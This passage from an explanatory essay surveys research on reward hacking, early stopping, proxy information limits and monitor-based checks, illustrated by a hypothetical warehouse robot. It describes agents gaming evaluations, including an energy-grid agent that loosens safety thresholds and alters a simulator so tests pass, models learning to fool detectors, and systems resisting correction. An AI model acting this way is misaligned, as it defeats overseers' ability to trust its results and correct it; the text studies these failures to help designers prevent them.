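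The larger worry is that the method may favour solutions that are flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they didn't see such a solution in their experiments. Closing the corner could plausibly be one. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability *p* that the robot closes the corner instead of waiting, and closing earns 2 more points of proxy reward. If *p* is a logistic function of that parameter, the slope of the expected proxy reward is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.02 when *p* is 0.99, so the penalty almost vanishes once the robot nearly always closes the corner.

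### Stopping when the proxy rises too slowly

Designers can also leave the objective alone and end training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. The rule again uses occupancy measures. It depends on the *angle* between the proxy and the true reward, which are treated as directions in the space of occupancy measures after removing any part that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

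The designers need an upper limit, θ, on that angle. They stop at the first policy π*ᵢ* for which the next step satisfies:

[*J*(π*ᵢ*₊₁) − *J*(π*ᵢ*)] / ‖η*ᵢ*₊₁ − η*ᵢ*‖ < sin θ × ‖*R*‖

Here η is the occupancy measure and ‖*R*‖ is the length of the proxy's direction. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

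The reason is geometric. If both rewards are scaled to length 1, a step at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy by cos φ per unit. The angle between the step and the true reward can be as large as φ + θ, in which case the true reward changes by cos(φ + θ) per unit. This is negative once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

Suppose θ is 30°, so training should stop when the proxy's rate of gain falls below 0.5. At first the robot improves the proxy directly, at a rate of 1. Then it reaches a limit, such as a bench with no more room for tools, and can continue only at 70° to the proxy. The rate drops to 0.34, so the designers stop. If they went on, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.17 per unit or rise by as much as 0.77.

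If the true angle is no larger than θ, the true reward can't fall at any step before the stopping point. If the rate of gain also only declines during training, no other policy in the run has a better worst case than the one at the stopping point. But if the true angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as if the designers had not stopped training early.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds with randomly chosen pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Stopping could lose reward even in the other four-fifths of the experiments, where there was no such fall to prevent.

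They also prove a limit on how much true reward can be lost by following the rule, compared with the best policy. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the loss is at most the distance between the two policies farthest apart, minus cos θ times the distance training has covered. If those policies are 10 units apart and training covered 6 with θ at 30°, the loss is at most 10 − 5.2 = 4.8. If training covered only 2, the limit is 8.3.

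To estimate θ, the warehouse designers could ask experts to rate a sample of the robot's behaviour and compare the ratings with the proxy. They would then have to calculate occupancy, which takes a lot of computation and is noisy in a large system. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where the true reward must not fall.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

A good enough proxy would make stopping early unnecessary. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain if a very capable agent will maximise it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that designers fix in advance.

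A very capable agent with the wrong reward may do enormous damage, whereas an untrained robot falls over and does neither good nor harm. In one example, an agent that runs software for an energy grid is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely.

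They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*†. This lies between the value of the best policy chosen without any information and the lower value that a capable agent gets by maximising an arbitrary reward. Avoiding catastrophe then requires:

*I*(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1/*p*) × D_KL(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2)

*V̄* and *σ̄* are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward chosen without information. The divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

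In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the *σ̄* term drops out. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the threshold is one half, the divergence is about 4 bits. If any given outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The requirement multiplies because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. They have to supply a safe choice for each possibility, and the theorem assumes that they can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another.

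Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but a label saying which of two answers is better carries at most one bit. Supplying the information this way would therefore take at least 4 million labels, about 14 times as many as Ackermann and colleagues used for their summarisation experiments. Written instructions could supply some of it more efficiently. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, as an illustration rather than a measurement. Specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and there could be millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

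The independence assumption is the weakest part, because people often learn about new outcomes from similar ones. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, and replaces *p* with the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. Their argument is doubtful for broad groups. "Nobody gets hurt" covers countless detailed outcomes, and the robot can almost always bring about at least one of them. If *p* is close to 1 for such a group, the theorem's requirement in the example falls back to about 4 bits, though more may still be needed.

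Their last theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, is more hopeful. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that such policies aren't always equally good. The robot's single decision under a KL penalty followed this pattern, with a small rise in true value before the collapse. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a good level of optimisation, or provide a way to find one.

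Marklund and colleagues interpret KL penalties and early stopping as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. The information penalty is similar, but it limits how much the robot's actions depend on the state, not how much the robot learns in training. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, which their theorem about fixed rewards doesn't cover.

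### The case for a general limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David go further and argue that all general-purpose AI needs a limit on how strongly developers optimise it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. **Training never fully achieves its objective.** The shortfall is the sum of three errors. The model may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), the training data may differ from the real world (estimation error), and the training algorithm may not find the best available solution (optimisation error).
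2. **The objective isn't quite what the developers want**, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.
3. **Strong optimisation can turn these gaps into harm.** Whether it does depends mainly on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the true goal.
4. **Nobody can find the breaking point in advance**, since that would require a formula for the true goal. A general-purpose system has many aspects that the proxy leaves open, so a harmful gap is a plausible default.
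5. **The failure may be irreversible.** Because of instrumental convergence, a capable system with the wrong goal may resist correction and escape human control.

They propose either stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't improve beyond a certain point.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but small errors need not lead to disaster. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation remains useful when the true goal has the heavier tail, and that the results behind step 3 cover only particular families of distributions. The tests of two open reward models described earlier mostly found light-tailed scores. Some philosophers also dispute step 5. David Thorstad, for example, questions what the power-seeking theorems show.

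Step 4 also creates a problem for the proposal itself, because nobody can say how large the safety margin should be without knowing where the breaking point is. Developers may still detect trouble as it develops, from a growing gradient or a falling score on held-out tasks. This works well for failures they can reverse, such as a warehouse robot closing a corner, but poorly for a system that can hide its behaviour or prevent its own correction.

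A limit on capacity could encourage gaming. If the robot's policy is limited to 100 bits, it can't learn ten jobs, but it can still learn to close the corner. Stopping training early has the same drawback if the robot learns to close the corner first.

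## Running the checks together

Every defence described so far misses some failures, so the designers need to run several on the same policy and compare the results. They also have to decide what to do when a check fails. The obvious response is to train the robot until it passes, but that makes the check less informative. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

### Writing down the cheapest exploit

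Before training, the designers can work out the least effort that would earn a good score on each signal in the reward. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, did this for five signals and then trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, on each. The model had to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. They ran the training three times for each signal and kept everything else the same.

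| Signal | Li and Shi's description | Runs that kept proving theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Gameable | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress towards the goal | Aligned with the goal | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress, paid only if the proof succeeds | Not gameable | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress and a penalty for errors | Misaligned penalty | 1 of 3 |
| Penalty for errors alone | Gameable by not trying | 0 of 3 |

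Li and Shi predicted that a model trained on the penalty alone would avoid errors by attempting nothing, and it did. They call this the *inaction trap*. But the credit for valid steps survived all three runs even though it could be gamed, so a possible exploit may never appear in training. They conclude that a signal's survival depends on how hard it is to game, which doesn't fit the result for valid-step credit. A simpler explanation is that doing nothing avoids every penalty but earns no credit. The results varied so much between runs that they report only which signals survived.

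Survival also doesn't show that a signal is harmless. Li and Shi note that credit for well-formed steps can hold a model back once it has mastered the task. In a customer-service test, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop making risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

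The recommendation is to penalise specific actions that software can check, while always keeping a reward for the result. On a set of command-line tasks, this combination cut violations from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, and the model took more productive actions. The model solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the benefit for a more capable agent is uncertain.

In the warehouse, the easiest way to avoid a penalty for entering Ben's walkway is to stay on the charger. The easiest way to raise the share of available jobs is to close the corner where Ana does worst, and the easiest way to keep Ben's approval may be to make him depend on the lamp. The designers should have a check for each of these before training starts.

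### Which check detects which failure

The table compares five checks. The *held-out score* uses the training software on new task families. The *state-verified score* uses equipment the robot can't reach to count the orders Ana actually completes. The *options log* records, from random trials, which listed jobs Ana can do and which routes Ben can take. For *shifts without the robot*, the designers switch the robot off, including its lamp. *Distance from the reference* is the total KL divergence from the original trusted policy.

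| Failure | Held-out score | State-verified score | Options log | Shifts without the robot | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training tasks | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Removing options | Sometimes | Sometimes | Detects | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Cultivating reliance | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Tampering with the score | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses | Sometimes |
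| An exploit that works everywhere | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses | Sometimes |
| A rare irreversible act | Misses | Sometimes | Detects afterwards | Detects afterwards | Misses |

Most of the entries marked "sometimes" depend on details of the set-up. When the robot removes an option, the held-out score falls only if the new tasks need that option. The state-verified score falls only if it includes orders that nobody can start any more. A large distance from the reference shows that the robot's behaviour has changed a lot, but real learning also causes large changes.

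Switching the lamp off is the only check that detects reliance. Ben can still take any route when somebody asks him to, so the options log looks normal even if he has stopped choosing routes for himself. The designers have to repeat the check over several months, because a single early test would come before the reliance had grown.

Even the checks that work catch rare irreversible acts too late. If the robot does something irreversible on one shift in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that it won't do it in 200 test shifts. The designers should make such acts physically impossible where they can, for instance by not giving the robot the key to the tool room.

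Complexity penalties and early stopping aren't in the table because they limit what the robot learns but don't detect anything.

### One run at three checkpoints

Suppose the designers made one mistake. They fixed the list of jobs for the options log, but the software that calculates the training score still drops any order that nobody can start. They save the robot's policy at three points in training and run the checks on each saved version.

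| Checkpoint | Training score | Held-out score | State-verified score | Ana's options (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 2.32 |

From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, the training score rises by 0.15 and the held-out and state-verified scores each rise by 0.12, so most of the improvement is real. Ana can still do six jobs (2.58 bits), but she now completes them more reliably.

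At checkpoint 3, the training score has risen by another 0.20, while the held-out score has barely moved. The state-verified score shows that the share of all orders Ana completes has fallen by 14 percentage points. This is worse than the robot just fitting its training tasks, which the first two scores alone would suggest and which would waste time but do no damage. If each state-verified score comes from 400 independent orders, the standard error of the 14-point drop is about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

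The options log shows that Ana can now do only five jobs (2.32 bits), and it shows which job she lost. That job was in the corner, and the robot has parked a pallet across the entrance. The held-out tasks use benches elsewhere, so their score didn't fall.

The designers can now check whether this explains the whole training score. The five jobs outside the corner make up 58% of orders, and Ana completes 55% of all orders. If the designers drop the orders that nobody can start, her completion rate is 0.55/0.58, or 0.95, which matches the training score. They have no reason to suspect tampering as well, though counting the tags by hand would be an easy precaution.

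They should choose checkpoint 2. Selecting by training score would pick checkpoint 3, just as an automatic search picked Codex's lookup table over a working compiler. Training for longer to fix the problem is also risky. Zhao and colleagues found that further search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and that the worst gaps often grew.

Before resuming from checkpoint 2, the designers should:

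1. Reopen the corner and count every order in the training score, whether or not anybody can start it.
2. Go through the recordings to find when the robot first blocked the corner. It may already have done so occasionally at checkpoint 2, too rarely to affect the averages.
3. Write down the cheapest exploit of the repaired score. The robot might now equip Ana for the commonest orders and neglect the rest.
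4. Save checkpoints more often, and keep measuring distance from the original reference policy.

The designers must leave the final task families unopened throughout, along with any recordings or scores from them. They should also reserve one method of scoring those tasks, such as having an outside packer inspect the finished goods. They have already used the other checks to choose a checkpoint and repair the reward, so good results on those checks are now weaker evidence.

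### Why effort moves to whatever is measured

The robot neglected the corner because the score stopped counting it. Wang and Huang model this kind of neglect with an agent that divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. The evaluation measures only some of them. Each quality has a true importance, *w*, and each measured quality also has a weight in the evaluation, *r*. The agent behaves as if the weights were:

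- measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers really want, drives the agent's behaviour. Effort has diminishing returns, so the agent does best by spreading it until another hour on any quality would add the same weighted value. Unmeasured qualities lose the largest share of their true weight, so they tend to get too little effort.

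Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between bringing tools, which the score measures, and keeping the aisles clear, which it doesn't. Both tasks have a *w* of 1, tools have an *r* of 1, and *e* hours on either task produce 2√*e* units of quality. The best division gives each task hours in proportion to the square of its weight.

| λ | Hours on tools | Hours on aisles | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
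| 0 (the designers' choice) | 5 | 5 | 8.94 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 8.49 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 6.92 |

The robot doesn't need to deceive anybody or touch the sensors for this to happen.

Wang and Huang propose predicting which qualities an agent will neglect by dividing each quality's weight in the agent's behaviour by its true importance. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever *r* is below *w*, but this doesn't follow from the model, in which effort depends on how the qualities compare with each other. If *r* for tools falls to 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the robot still spends 7.6 hours on tools instead of five, because aisles have lost even more weight.

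The problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use. If each tool and each interacting pair of tools counts as one quality, ten tools make 55 qualities and forty make 820. With five checks per tool, the designers would cover 50 of the 55 qualities (91%) but only 200 of the 820 (24%). Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

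A single check of the final result can cover many interactions at once, but it only catches faults that change the score. Checking whether Ana finishes an order covers every interaction that would stop her finishing it, but not a blocked aisle that only affects Ben. The paper argues that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves everything else uncontrolled. But the true objective in the paper's own model is also a single number, and the agent could not game an evaluation that matched it.

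### Does coverage fall as agents improve?

Wang and Huang conjecture that capable agents will start to degrade their own evaluation. This conjecture needs a further assumption that coverage never rises, and may fall, as agents become more capable. They assume this because capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, and a fixed evaluation captures less of it. The proofs about neglected qualities and growing numbers of tools don't depend on this assumption.

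SpecBench supports the part of the assumption about longer work. Its smallest projects average about 5,100 lines of code and its largest 45,600, with nearly the same average number of visible tests (53 and 54). The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But more capable models had smaller gaps on the same set of projects, the opposite of what the assumption suggests.

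Training after the initial stage may matter more than capability in determining how often a model exploits shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. Each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so these rates are rough. Models with rates near zero also took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks.

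There is some evidence for a threshold in model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a hack rate of only 0.08, and that visible hacking in that setting appeared only in larger models. But the model best at explaining how to exploit the evaluation, Llama 3 8B Instruct, hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, so being able to explain an exploit does not mean a model will use it.

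Evaluators can also restore coverage. When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, the exploit rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the models' success. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on software tasks that took hours. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none of the exploits earned any reward. An attempt used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work.

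The assumption therefore looks plausible when the evaluation stays fixed and the tasks grow, but not as a general law. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from different models' hacking rates, and recommends reporting details such as what the models could inspect and how researchers identified an exploit. A direct test would give weaker and stronger agents the same tasks and the same checker, then measure what share of the real faults in their work the checker missed. These studies instead measured how often agents exploited a test, which also depends on how willing the agents were to do so.

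### What a failed check should trigger

Running more checks produces more false alarms. If five independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will fail at about 23% of checkpoints where nothing is wrong. The designers should therefore repeat a failed check on fresh orders before discarding any training. But if a check flags a possible irreversible act, they should stop the robot before investigating.

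If the failure is real, they should return to the last checkpoint that passed, find the cause and fix it, as they did with the missing orders. If they instead added the check to the reward, the robot would learn to pass it by whatever method it found first.

The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a simple calculation to show why a check becomes less informative when it is used in training. Suppose ten of every 100 trained robots are honest, and a check passes 90% of honest robots and 10% of dishonest ones. Nine honest robots and nine dishonest ones pass, so a robot that passes has a 50% chance of being honest. If the designers penalise failure during training and the check is easy to fool, the dishonest robots learn to pass it. Nearly all 100 robots then pass, and the chance that a passing robot is honest falls back to about 10%.

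According to the post, several decent, independent checks could be as good as one very good check. With two such checks, about eight honest robots and one dishonest robot would pass both, which raises the chance that a robot that passes is honest to 90%. If both checks use the same tags, though, the second adds very little.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a check can also change how many robots are honest. The odds that a passing robot is honest are:

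odds after passing = (pass rate of honest robots / pass rate of dishonest robots) × odds before the check

If training on the check made 60 of the 100 robots honest and taught all 100 to pass, a passing robot would have a 60% chance of being honest. That is better than the 50% from using the check only to reject robots. But the check would no longer distinguish honest robots from dishonest ones, so the designers would need another check to find out whether training had worked.

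Rejecting robots is also expensive. Only 18 in 100 pass in the example, so the designers would need between five and six full training runs for each robot that passes. The reply adds that each failure is evidence against the training method as well as the individual robot. If every available method produces dishonest robots, retraining until one passes will eventually let a dishonest one through, after ten attempts on average, so the designers should change the method after several failures.

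Experiments confirm that a check can look good before training and work badly as part of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model in three settings where it could game the reward, with ten runs per arrangement. In their main tests, a check's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it prevented gaming. Artificial checks that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. More capable AI judges also tended to hold up better, which is another reason to doubt that coverage must fall as AI improves.

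Keeping a similar judge in reserve may not help much. Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training also lost accuracy on the trained model's output. For checks that read a model's internal activity, they recommend dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but it didn't always prevent gaming.

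A good reading on a check that is part of the reward can also mean very little. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found near-zero readings both in runs with little reward hacking and in runs where it was almost total. Only hidden tests of the finished programs distinguished them. Li and Shi found that a model's judgments of its own customer-service work predicted failures much better than fixed rules did, but when those judgments became the training reward, the model's success fell to zero.

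The warehouse designers should therefore keep the options log out of the reward, even though the robot would probably learn faster with it. For the final test, they should choose a check that works differently from the ones they have already used. The outside packer is better than another camera, because whatever fooled the first camera might also fool the second.
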